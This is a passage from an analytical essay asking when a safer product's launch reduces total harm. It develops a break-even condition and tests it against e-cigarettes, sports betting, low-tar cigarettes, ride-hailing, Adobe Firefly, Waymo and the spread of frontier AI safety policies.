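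Observational evidence on whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit is mixed. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* reports that English smokers used e-cigarettes in about 40% of their attempts to quit in 2023–2024, and that the odds of success were nearly twice as high in those attempts as in others. The review also cites two 2021 meta-analyses of observational studies that found no such link. Their results probably differ from those of trials partly because smokers in a trial have agreed to try to quit, while many people who buy an e-cigarette in a shop don't plan to. Another meta-analysis in the review found that about 70% of successful quitters were still vaping after six months or longer, so most people who switch remain exposed to whatever risk vaping carries.

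### Teenagers who vape

Among new users, regulators worry most about teenagers. The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks American students in grades 6 to 12 what tobacco products they have used in the past 30 days. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* reports that the share who had vaped fell from 20% in 2019 to 6% in 2024. The FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026) reports that 5.2% had vaped in 2025, or about 1.44 million students, while 1.4% had smoked cigarettes. More than a quarter of the students who vaped did so every day, and nearly nine in ten used flavoured products.

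Researchers disagree about whether these teenagers count as newcomers. Many studies that follow teenagers over time have found that those who vape are more likely to smoke later. Some researchers conclude that vaping leads teenagers to smoke by getting them addicted to nicotine and used to inhaling it. If they are right, vaping harms young people not only through its own toxicity but also by leading some of them to the worse product.

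Others reply that the same kind of teenager tries both vaping and cigarettes, so the two habits would go together even if neither caused the other. On this view, vaping may divert some teenagers who would otherwise have smoked. *Findings from the 2025 National Youth Tobacco Survey* (2026), an analysis on a tobacco policy blog, starts from a theory of adolescent risk-taking in which taking risks isn't necessarily a sign that something is wrong with a teenager's brain. If a certain number of teenagers will take some risk whatever adults do, the important question is which risk they would have taken without e-cigarettes.

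National rates of vaping and smoking among young people both fell between 2022 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of either view. If vaping led large numbers of teenagers to cigarettes, a wave of young smokers should have followed after 2019, and smoking should have risen when vaping collapsed if vaping mainly kept teenagers away from cigarettes. Weaker effects could still exist, because taxes, a higher minimum age for buying tobacco and the pandemic also affected both trends. But a fifth of students once vaped, and smoking did not rise after most of them stopped, so many of them would probably never have smoked.

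### The American test for new tobacco products

American law requires regulators to make nearly the same calculation before a new tobacco product can go on sale. Under section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer has to show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must consider the whole population, weighing how much more likely the product makes current tobacco users to stop against how much more likely it makes non-users to start. The FDA must refuse the product if the manufacturer doesn't provide the evidence.

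The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), its assessment of Juul, sets out how the agency applies this test to e-cigarettes. The evidence of benefit has to be stronger when the risk to young people is greater. Because flavours attract teenagers, the maker of a flavoured e-cigarette has to show that it gets more adults to give up or greatly reduce smoking than a tobacco-flavoured one does. The FDA therefore compares the product with a less risky one that serves the same purpose, as well as with cigarettes. This takes into account the better version that the company could have shipped. If a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette helps as many smokers and attracts fewer teenagers, a fruit-flavoured version adds risk without any further benefit.

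The FDA has also found that limits on advertising and sales do not protect teenagers enough for it to relax this requirement for flavoured products. It thinks only a lock on the device itself might do so. The FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* (2026) announcement mentions four flavoured e-cigarettes that it has since authorised, which work only after checking the user's age and then keep confirming, for example by fingerprint, that the same adult is using them.

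On 23 June 2022, the FDA rejected Juul's first application and ordered its products off the market, before weighing how many smokers would quit against how many people would start. The FDA (2024) explained that Juul's data were insufficient and conflicting on whether the products could damage genes and whether harmful chemicals leached from the pods. Without knowing *h*(safer), the agency could not complete the calculation. It suspended the order within two weeks to review the science further, and withdrew it in June 2024, partly because courts had since ruled on similar refusals.

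In July 2025 the FDA authorised the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol pods. Its evidence on switching came mainly from two studies. In an online randomised trial, about 18% of smokers who used the tobacco-flavoured product switched completely. The company also followed a group of Juul users for two years, and a statistical model of that data gave a switching rate of 38% to 52%. The FDA contrasted this with published quit rates of 5% to 6% for smokers who try unaided and 8% to 9% for those who use nicotine replacement. That comparison favours Juul, because the people in the two-year study may have been readier to change than the average smoker. Menthol users were 11% to 15% more likely to switch than users of the tobacco flavour, which the FDA accepted as the added benefit it requires of a flavoured product.

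The review also estimates that the lifetime cancer risk from Juul's vapour is less than 5% of the risk from cigarettes. If Juul did 5% as much harm as smoking in every respect, the simple break-even condition would require only one user in twenty to be a smoker who switched completely. But most smokers in the trial did not switch completely, and some who did would have quit anyway. Subtracting the 5% to 6% who quit unaided from the trial's 18% gives an *r* of only 12% or 13%, so *d* has to exceed about 40%. With the two-year study's switching rates, *d* has to exceed only 11% to 15%.

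These rough illustrations ignore participants who cut down without quitting, which makes Juul look worse than it is. They also treat cancer as the only harm, although vaping might be closer to smoking in its effects on the heart or on addiction. Still, for a product about twenty times safer by one measure, the break-even share ranges from 5% to 40%, depending on how many of its users give up the worse product.

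The FDA found that Juul is about as addictive as cigarettes for adult smokers, which helps explain why smokers accept it as a substitute. According to the agency, this also means that people who take up Juul without having used tobacco are likely to become regular users. Addictiveness therefore raises both *r* among smokers and the harm to newcomers, and a developer cannot easily separate the two effects.

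Stanton Glantz, a longtime critic of the tobacco industry, thinks the FDA misjudged both the benefits to smokers and the risks to young people. In *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass*, Glantz (2025) says the agency overlooked a 2024 meta-analysis which found that using both cigarettes and e-cigarettes is not a step toward quitting cigarettes. He says it also overlooked a study, based on the FDA's own survey data, in which smokers who vaped to quit were more likely to end up using both products than to switch completely or stop. He adds that the agency sidestepped the tradeoff with young people. Senator Durbin's office (2025) wrote to the FDA asking how Juul had fixed the application the agency rejected in 2022, and whether the agency had considered Juul's history of use by young people.

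Juul went on sale in 2015 and applied for authorisation in July 2020, the year after one in five students reported vaping. PBS's *Juul can continue selling e-cigarettes as FDA says vaping benefits outweigh risks* reports that the company has paid billions of dollars to settle lawsuits over its part in the rise in youth vaping. By 2024 only about one in eight young people who vaped had used a Juul product in the past month, and the FDA judged the product by the market as it then stood. Its decision may be correct for 2025, but it does not show that the 2015 launch would have passed the same test.

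When the authorisation came, Juul Labs (2025) said that more than two million Americans had used its products to switch completely from smoking. Even if that figure is right, to check the break-even condition we also need to know how many of them would have quit anyway and how many people started using nicotine because of Juul.

In August 2026 the FDA authorised a successor, JUUL2. At six weeks, 20% to 35% of smokers who used its tobacco flavour had stopped smoking completely, as had 28% to 49% of those who used menthol. These rates look much better than Cochrane's, but many people who quit for six weeks relapse before six months.

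### Sports betting since 2018

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most of the country. According to *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, 39 states and the District of Columbia have since legalised it. Supporters argued that Americans were already betting with illegal bookmakers and offshore websites, and that licensed companies would replace them. The licensed product is safer in some respects. Jonathan Cohen, who studies gambling policy and criticises the legal industry, points out that licensed companies pay out winnings and don't rig their games, while many illegal sites let people bet on credit and don't check new users' ages.

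States legalised betting at different times, so researchers can compare how spending or debt changed in states that had just legalised it with how it changed over the same period in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without legalisation.

Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, applied this method to spending records from more than 80 million bank and card accounts. They also accounted for people who cross a state line to bet, since ignoring them would understate the effect of legalisation. They estimate that legalisation increased total spending with the main legal betting companies roughly tenfold. In a separate estimate, average quarterly spending per person rose by $46, from $2.50 before legalisation. The share of people who bet with these companies rose by 3.1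 percentage points.

Those figures come only from legal companies, so they do not show how much of the new spending used to go to illegal bookmakers. Credit records show missed loan payments whether the bets were legal or illegal. Goss and Mangrum found that the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 10.7%. If legal betting had only replaced a more dangerous kind, people's finances should have stayed the same or improved. Dividing the rise by the 3.1% who took up betting implies an increase of about 10 percentage points among the new bettors. Goss and Mangrum call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, since it assumes that legalisation affected debts only through those people's betting.

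The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. Goss and Mangrum estimate that the median credit score fell by about one point. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, which uses credit reports from about 7 million consumers, finds a drop of 0.7 points when a state legalises any sports betting, but about 12 points when online betting arrives in a state that already allows betting in person. The two studies measure different changes, but that doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gap. Both find that bankruptcies, missed payments or other signs of excessive debt become more common.

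*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) used the accounts of about 230,000 households to trace where the money for new bets came from after betting was legalised. Households put about 14% less into investments such as shares than they otherwise would have, and each extra dollar of betting reduced investment by nearly a dollar. Households that were already short of money increased their credit card balances by about $368 more than others did, and overdrew their bank accounts more often. Bettors also tended to raise their deposits over time. A product can therefore expand a market through its existing customers as well as through new ones, so counting customers would not capture all of the growth.

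Baker and colleagues found no fall in spending on lotteries or online poker, so in their data legal betting did not displace even other legal gambling. But in June 2026 Smith found in state lottery accounts that revenue fell by 10% to 13% after legalisation. The lottery accounts may be the better evidence, because many people buy lottery tickets with cash, which bank records can't trace. A lottery ticket is probably less dangerous than a betting app on a phone, so if Smith is right, some spending moved from a milder product to a riskier one.

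Other signs suggest that gambling problems increased. Marquette Law School's *What the Research Shows about Mobile Sports Betting* (2025) cites one study in which calls to gambling helplines rose 75% after legalisation. In another, internet searches about gambling addiction rose 35% in Illinois and 37% in Michigan. Some of the extra calls may come from people who already had a problem and saw the helpline number in a betting company's advertisement.

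### Did illegal betting fall?

Industry figures suggest that illegal bookmakers lost market share while their business grew. The American Gaming Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that illegal bookmakers took 24% of sports betting revenue, down from 36% three years earlier. But Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* adds that the amount bet illegally rose by roughly $20 billion, to $84 billion a year. The association also estimated that one bettor in ten used only illegal channels. We would expect the illegal market's share to fall if a safer product mostly added new customers. The illegal market might have grown even faster without legalisation, but the association's figures cannot show that.

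These figures may not be reliable anyway. Pempus (2025), in *Completely Made Up Numbers*, notes that two of the association's own members put the illegal share at about 75%. Illegal bookmakers publish no accounts, and exaggerating the threat helps legal companies argue for legalisation in new states and against higher taxes.

Legal sports betting began in Massachusetts in early 2023. Drysdale (2024), in *Legalization didn't undercut illegal sports betting in Massachusetts* for the State House News Service, reports that the proportion of monthly gamblers who bet illegally on sports did not change between 2022 and 2023. Legal betting may have needed more time to displace illegal betting. In UMass Amherst's later surveys, exclusive use of illegal platforms fell from 13.5% in 2022 to 6.8%, while participation in sports betting almost doubled, from 16.7% to 32.6%. Informal bets among friends and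 family fell by about a third, so legal companies drew some people away from one of the safest kinds of gambling as well as from the most dangerous. Gambling harms remained higher in 2024 than before legalisation, according to UMass Amherst's *Rates of Sports Betting and Problem Gambling Increased Among Monthly Gamblers*.

Some evidence fits the industry's claim that a legal option draws people away from an illegal one. Dorson (2025) describes search data from another industry group, in which people looked for Bovada, a large offshore betting site, most often in states without legal online betting. The top five were Mississippi, Alabama, Georgia, California and Texas. However, the data do not track the same states before and after a change in the law, and states that legalised betting may already have differed from the others.

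On the best reading of this evidence, legalisation displaced some illegal betting and created much more new betting. Cohen (2026), in *Sports Betting Critics Should Focus Their Ire More On The Illegal Market*, describes the break-even condition when he says he thinks illegal sites are more dangerous for many of their users, yet legal ones can do much more total harm because they have brought in so many new gamblers. He concludes that governments should pursue illegal operators and tighten the rules for legal ones. The safer-alternative argument tends to leave out the option of reducing use of the worse product directly, which does not require anyone to launch a safer one.

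### Switching between AI assistants

A company that launches a careful AI assistant needs to know how many of its users come from less careful assistants, how much those users cut back on the less careful ones, and how many users are new to AI. Juul and betting companies need equivalent figures for their own products, but the company cannot get its figures from the evidence on e-cigarettes and betting, because addiction, price and convenience affect each market differently.

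In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to language models from many companies. He finds that people adopt new models quickly and that use levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others mainly take business from competing models. Many apps use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing.

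Given these findings, a developer can't assume that its launch will displace rivals, because some launches mostly expand the market. It also can't assume that everyone who adopts its model has left another one, because many apps keep both. In the break-even condition, *d* varies from one release to the next and *r* is often well below 1.

But the behavior of apps on OpenRouter is a poor guide to how people use chatbots on their phones. A developer can often change models with a line of code and pay only for what the app uses, while someone who has used one assistant for a year may have a subscription, saved conversations and a habit. A customer who is new to OpenRouter may also have used AI for years through another service. So Fradkin's figures do not show how many people use several assistants, or what share of a new assistant's users are new to AI. He also describes what happened around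 each release without identifying what the release caused. Two models may grow together because both are improving, or one may lose users who were about to leave anyway.

A randomised launch would give much better evidence. Suppose a company has 20,000 people on a waiting list and admits half of them, chosen at random. Three months later, 6,000 of those admitted regularly use the new assistant. A careless rival has 3,000 regular users among those admitted and 4,500 among those still waiting. The launch has therefore led 1,500 people to give up the rival, or one for every four regular users of the new assistant. The company now knows that *d* × *r* = 25% without having to estimate either term separately. A product 60% less harmful than the rival would fail, because it needs more than 40%, while one 80% less harmful would pass. If the product caused spillover, the rival would have more users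 among those admitted than among those still waiting, and the result would be negative.

The company would need participants' permission to track their use of other assistants, or would have to rely on what they reported. It should measure hours or conversations as well as users, since someone who keeps the careless assistant for the most sensitive conversations has not really switched. People who join a waiting list are probably keener on AI than the public, so a smaller share of them will be newcomers than in a general release.

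Companies that will not randomise could release an assistant in different regions at different times, as the states did with betting. Independent researchers could then track the use of every assistant through phone, browser or payment records. They could also study withdrawals, as they did when Pornhub left some American states, to measure how many people switch to a rival and how many go without. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Italians had few good alternatives at the time, so the share who switched then would probably understate the share who would switch now.

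The cheapest method is to ask new users what they would have used otherwise. Their answers are less reliable than experimental results, because people are bad at predicting what they would have done and may want to please the company. But a developer that justifies its launch by saying it will displace worse products, and hasn't even asked users this question, has no estimate of *d*.

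## How a careful entrant can make a risky product acceptable

Even a reliable estimate of *d* covers only the safer product's own users. A launch can also affect people who never use that product, because a respectable company may make the whole category look acceptable and so bring customers to its careless rivals.

Organisation theorists say a type of business has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted, as they do supermarkets, and sociopolitical legitimacy when it conforms to accepted rules and standards. New industries usually lack both, which makes it hard for their founders to find customers, staff and investors.

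A careful entrant can reassure users and so give a risky product the legitimacy it lacked. Someone who hears that a well-run company offers AI therapy may conclude that AI therapy is safe and download whichever app is free. Investors who see the company succeed may look for others like it to fund, and large firms that had worried about their reputations may enter too. Regulators may write rules with the respectable company in mind, and any competitor that meets the minimum can then get the same licence.

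If acceptance works this way, the first organisations of a new kind should make it easier to found more. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, studied American national labour unions from 1836 to 1985. In the models that fitted best, the rate at which new unions appeared depended on the number already in existence, but the relationship was a curve. In the usual version of this theory, the founding rate is proportional to

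exp(*αN* − *βN*²),

where *N* is the number of existing organisations. The first term represents growing legitimacy. The second represents competition for the same members or customers, which takes over once the field is crowded. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, chosen for illustration, a sixth organisation raises the founding rate by about 9%, while a sixty-first lowers it by about 2%. A careful company is therefore most likely to attract imitators if it enters early.

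*Organizational Form Emergence*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found that having more organisations of a given kind increases their legitimacy on average, but that the effect varies widely between populations of organisations. The effect on founding rates tended to be stronger in manufacturing and among for-profit firms. Legitimacy can also make it harder for newcomers to enter a field. Archibald (2008) found that sociopolitical legitimacy at first helped new self-help groups to form, but later hindered them because people had a fixed idea of what such a group should be.

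These studies count organisations rather than customers, and they do not separate careful founders from careless ones. Rising demand could also have attracted both the early and later entrants. The studies make legitimation a reasonable worry for an AI company, but the company can't use them to estimate how many people its launch will send to its rivals.

### Adding spillover to the break-even condition

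Let *L* be the number of extra people who use a worse product for each user of the safer one, and suppose that they would otherwise have used nothing. Each user of the safer product then adds a further *L* × *h*(worse) of harm through careless rivals, so shipping lowers total harm only if

*d* > *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) + *L*.

The earlier product has a million users and harms 4 in every 100,000, while its rival harms 10. If *L* is 0.1, the launch also sends 100,000 people to the rival, and 10 of them are harmed. The launch then reduces harm overall only if more than 50% of the product's users come from the rival, up from 40% without this spillover. If 45% do, the launch causes a net five cases of harm, though it would have prevented five without the spillover.

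The same spillover makes a bigger relative difference to a very safe product. A product that does 5% as much harm as its rival needs *d* to exceed 15% instead of 5%, and even a completely harmless one needs more than 10%. (The fraction *r* in the earlier condition already covers how the safer product's own users change their use of the rival, so *L* should count only other people.)

*L* is also harder to measure than *d*. A randomised waiting list would miss most of it, because the people waiting see the same headlines and live under the same laws as those admitted. Comparing regions would catch local effects but miss the effects of a national law or a broad rise in investment. The best available evidence therefore comes from industries where investors, regulators and rivals have had time to respond.

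### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette makers began fitting filters in the early 1950s, and American public health authorities endorsed low-tar brands in the following decade. Tar causes cancer, so cigarettes with less tar seemed likely to cause less cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) explains why they did not.

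A machine measured each brand's tar by drawing on the cigarette in a standard way. Manufacturers put small holes in the paper around the filter, so the machine drew in air along with the smoke. But to get their usual nicotine, smokers took bigger and faster puffs, smoked more cigarettes, or covered the holes with their lips or fingers. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, this behaviour, called compensation, restored the tar as well.

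The companies expected smokers to compensate and designed for it. They had learned that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, and internal tests showed that smokers got the same amounts of tar and nicotine from Light cigarettes as from regular ones. Company documents also describe more promising ideas, such as treating tobacco with palladium to reduce carcinogens. But the companies could hardly advertise a cigarette as less harmful while they denied that smoking caused any disease.

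Advertisers aimed the low-tar brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. By 2009, light cigarettes had almost 90% of the American market, according to *Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement* (Tindle, 2009). *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* reports that 43% of people in a telephone survey had at some point changed brand or style to reduce their health risk.

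It is less certain how many of these people would otherwise have quit. The Los Angeles Times' *Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit* (2009) describes a survey of about 31,000 smokers. Those who had switched brands were 58% more likely than the rest to have tried to quit, but 60% less likely to have succeeded. Switching may have weakened their resolve, or the smokers who found quitting hardest may have been the ones who switched. In another survey, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, smokers of light cigarettes were more likely to be planning to quit and more confident that they could, but no more likely to have tried before.

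The evidence that low-tar cigarettes failed to reduce disease is stronger. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than twenty years apart. People in the later study smoked cigarettes with far less measured tar, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long they had smoked. Other studies did find less lung cancer among people who smoked low-tar brands. The National Cancer Institute suggests these people may have been more concerned about their health and more likely to quit or cut down later, which would make their cigarettes look safer than they were.

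If light cigarettes are as deadly as regular ones, *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) equals 1, and switching between them cannot reduce harm. Smokers who switched instead of quitting would then have missed the benefit of quitting and gained nothing from the switch. However, low-tar cigarettes are an unusual case of a careful entrant, because the companies selling them also sold the products they were supposed to improve on. Low-tar cigarettes became respectable largely because public health authorities trusted the smoking-machine tests.

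The European Union later made low tar compulsory for every manufacturer, with a limit of 10 milligrams per cigarette from 2004. But officials tested cigarettes with a smoking machine, and smokers could inhale more tar than the machine measured by covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers. American law instead targeted reassuring labels, and since 2010 it has barred companies from calling cigarettes "light", "mild" or "low" without the FDA's permission.

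### Ride-hailing in California

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with an app for ordering licensed limousines. In 2012 two smaller companies, Sidecar and Lyft, went further and let ordinary drivers carry passengers in their own cars. Neither company had a permit. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017) describes how both relied on a legal exemption for people who share rides without making a profit, and so asked passengers for "suggested donations". Their apps showed drivers and passengers each other's ratings, which made it feel safer to get into a stranger's car.

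Uber first demanded that the California Public Utilities Commission shut these unlicensed services down. When the commission did not do so quickly, Uber added a cheaper service called UberX in July 2012 and later opened it to drivers without commercial licences. Regulators had mostly left unlicensed services alone, and Uber (2013) argued in an April policy paper that staying out had put it at a disadvantage. It would therefore offer the same kind of service wherever a competitor had operated for 30 days without enforcement, which it called "tacit approval". If the authorities enforced the law clearly and consistently within those 30 days, Uber would stay out.

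Uber thus made "someone else is already doing it" a company rule. It also claimed to be a careful entrant because it promised insurance and background checks beyond what local regulators required of commercial drivers.

Investors funded Sidecar and Lyft even after the state had ordered both to stop. Sidecar raised $10 million in October 2012, and Lyft raised $15 million the following January. In September 2013, the commission created a new kind of licence for what it called transportation network companies. CPUC (2013) announced 28 rules, including criminal background checks, driver training, a 19-point car inspection and at least $1 million of insurance for each incident. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) opened the category to any organisation that used an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars, and required a permit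 for the company but not for its drivers.

In January, Uber argued that the commission had no authority over it. By July it welcomed the proposed rules, and it maintained in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) that UberX had taken such precautions from the start.

The evidence that one company's entry brought in another is unusually direct, because Uber gave its reason in public. But Uber had an interest in blaming its competitors, and it might eventually have offered the service anyway. The law also changed for other reasons. Flores and Rayle emphasise San Francisco's poor taxi service (in 2001, someone who phoned for a cab had a 40% chance of getting one), a mayor who wanted technology companies in the city, and a sympathetic president at the commission. The case also fits the theory imperfectly, because Uber's licensed limousines were arguably the more careful product, and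 Uber followed its rivals into the riskier one.

The new licence did bind everybody, and it demanded more insurance than the commission required of limousines. But the required cover applied only during a trip or on the way to one. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver who was waiting for his next request hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. California extended the required cover in 2014 to close this gap. It is still unclear whether ride-hailing made the roads safer. The economists Barrios, Hochberg and Yi estimated that it raised traffic deaths in American cities by about 3%, while Anderson and Davis estimated that Uber reduced American traffic deaths by about 4%.

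### Adobe's Firefly

Image generators can harm artists when they are trained on artists' work without consent or payment and their output then competes with that work. When Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, launched its Firefly generator in March 2023, artists were already suing Midjourney and other makers of image generators. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on its own licensed stock library, openly licensed images and work no longer under copyright. It advertised Firefly as safe for commercial use and soon offered to protect business customers against copyright claims.

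But the stock library had accepted AI-generated pictures since late 2022. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney. Adobe replied that only a small part of its training data was AI-generated, and that it checked every picture in the library for things like trademarks and recognisable characters. Those checks could catch an obvious copy but could not establish that Midjourney had permission to use the pictures it was trained on. Some contributors to the library also complained that they had uploaded their photographs before anyone told them about Firefly.

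These reports mean that Firefly differed less from its rivals than Adobe had claimed, but not that it was equivalent to a generator trained mostly on images taken from the web without permission.

Firefly also put image generation inside Photoshop, where it reached designers whose employers might have been nervous about lawsuits. This probably made AI images more acceptable at work, but there is little evidence on whether Firefly made its users more or less likely to use Midjourney. In 2025 Adobe made the spillover more direct by adding image models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs to its Firefly app. Adobe labels these models, but customers who came for the licensed model can now choose the others from the same menu.

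Later in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI copied the easier part of Adobe's offer by promising to defend certain customers against copyright claims, but they did not limit their training data to licensed work. Getty Images, which sells photographs, launched a generator trained only on its own licensed pictures. Adobe's example did not lead to a law requiring others to train only on licensed work. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it does not require a licence for each image.

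### Waymo and the case for a higher standard

A careful entrant can also help regulators. Companies often resist a rule by saying that nobody could meet it at a reasonable cost, and they lose that excuse if a competitor already does. In the early 1970s, American carmakers said they could not meet the exhaust limits due in 1975. Honda then produced an engine that met them, which weakened the carmakers' case, but the government still gave the industry an extra year.

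Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, could have a similar effect. It publishes data on its crashes and driverless miles, so outsiders can check its comparisons with human drivers. In 2025 its researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

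Waymo took part in both studies, but they are much better evidence of safety than Slingshot's sample conversations or a cigarette's score on a smoking machine, because they count injuries on real roads. They don't yet cover enough miles to compare death rates. American traffic kills someone about once every 80 million miles, so at that rate 56.7 million miles would produce less than one death on average.

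People use Waymo's safety figures to argue both for and against less proven robotaxis. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, cited them in The New York Times in December 2025 to argue for adopting self-driving cars faster. That kind of argument can benefit companies that have published much less data. Tesla, for example, launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and it has kept descriptions of its crashes out of public federal records by calling them confidential. Waymo's record is weak evidence about Tesla's safety because Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lasers. Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's chief executives, has used the record to put pressure on competitors. In October 2025 she said that companies that are not open about their fleets are not doing what it takes to earn the right to make roads safer.

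A regulator can limit the spillover by giving each company its own permits, as California did. In August 2023, the commission that had licensed Uber and Lyft allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Waymo kept its permits and continued operating. Cruise had presented its own safety figures, so it is hard to say whether Waymo's reputation had helped it win approval, but that reputation could not protect Cruise's permits after the crash.

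By the end of 2025, federal and state rules in America still required much less than Waymo had achieved. Federal regulators required companies to report certain crashes but set no maximum crash rate. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless car companies to get authorisation from the state, which grants it largely on the basis of their own statements that they comply. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is stricter and requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because Parliament based that standard on human drivers, the Act is not good evidence that Waymo's example produced a stricter law.

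### When rivals have to meet the standard

A binding standard can matter more than switching, because it protects people who stay with the worse products. Suppose the safer product has *n* users, the worse ones still have *W* users after the launch, and the launch leads to a rule that reduces the harm per user of the worse products by a fraction *k*. The condition becomes

*d* > *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) + *L* − *k* × *W* / *n*.

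With the earlier figures, the first two terms on the right add up to 0.5. If the safer product has a million users, the worse ones have five million, and the rule makes the worse ones 10% less harmful, the last term is also 0.5. The launch then breaks even without anyone switching. But a developer can count this benefit only if the rule would have come later, or not at all, without the launch.

California's ride-hailing licence is the clearest of these examples of competitors having to meet a common standard, and it covered precautions Uber had already promised to take. It also opened the market to every company that qualified, so it increased *L* as well as *k*. Firefly's rivals could copy the legal protection and ignore the licensing. Europe's limit on tar applied to every cigarette maker, but *k* was close to zero because the limit was based on smoke measured in a machine instead of what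 reached people's lungs. Waymo has a much better measure, but no American regulator had required its competitors to match it by the end of 2025.

A developer that justifies its launch by the rules it hopes to inspire should campaign for those rules before it launches, because a government will find it harder to refuse a product that voters already use. In its 2013 paper, Uber described Lyft and Sidecar as betting that they could win enough customers before regulators could stop them. A careful company that attracts many customers to a new category makes that bet safer for every other company in it. The developer should therefore also ask for permits that each company has to earn and can lose on its own record.

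## What a careful entrant does to its competitors

Competitors may copy a careful company even when no law makes them. Amodei gives this as a reason for founding Anthropic. He hoped the company would start a race to the top, which would reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. If this works, *k*, the fraction by which a launch makes rival products less harmful, can be large without any new rule. But a new company also adds competition, and the others may hurry in response.

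### How a race to the top would work

Amodei describes several ways for one company's good practices to spread. Competitors can adopt published safety techniques, and customers and journalists who have seen a practice at one company can start asking others for it. He describes hiring in the most detail. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few do, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

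Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, gave a similar account in an interview Wiblin recorded that July. He thinks a frontier company can work out safety measures that competitors can adopt without falling behind. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Food companies pledged to buy only cage-free eggs because it cost them little and even ten protesters created bad publicity. Karnofsky estimates that the companies have kept about half of these pledges, maybe more. He adds that a frontier company can tell the world how its models behave, which is useful whether or not competitors do the same.

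If he is right, practices that are easy to adopt are likely to spread, but practices that cause months of delay are not. Amodei's evidence about hiring is also only his own recollection, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

Amodei says that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing influence against acceleration, but that its record still supports the strategy overall. Checking that claim requires a practice that Anthropic adopted early and that outsiders can observe at other companies.

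### The spread of frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies are the best example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies by December 2025: these three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with policies announced them in 2025.

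Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, credits the company's example for the policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and points out that some competitors now use similar filters against bioweapons requests. The timing fits, but METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry, and most of the later companies published their policies only after promising governments that they would. Still, governments might not have asked for such documents if none had existed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, notes that the policies later became a foundation for regulation, including in California. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

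All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how the company will protect its models from theft. Fewer include commitments that could make a company fall behind its competitors. METR found that nine policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the policies differ in how often companies will test their models, and in whether a company would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it.

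Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two years after the first policy appeared, the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

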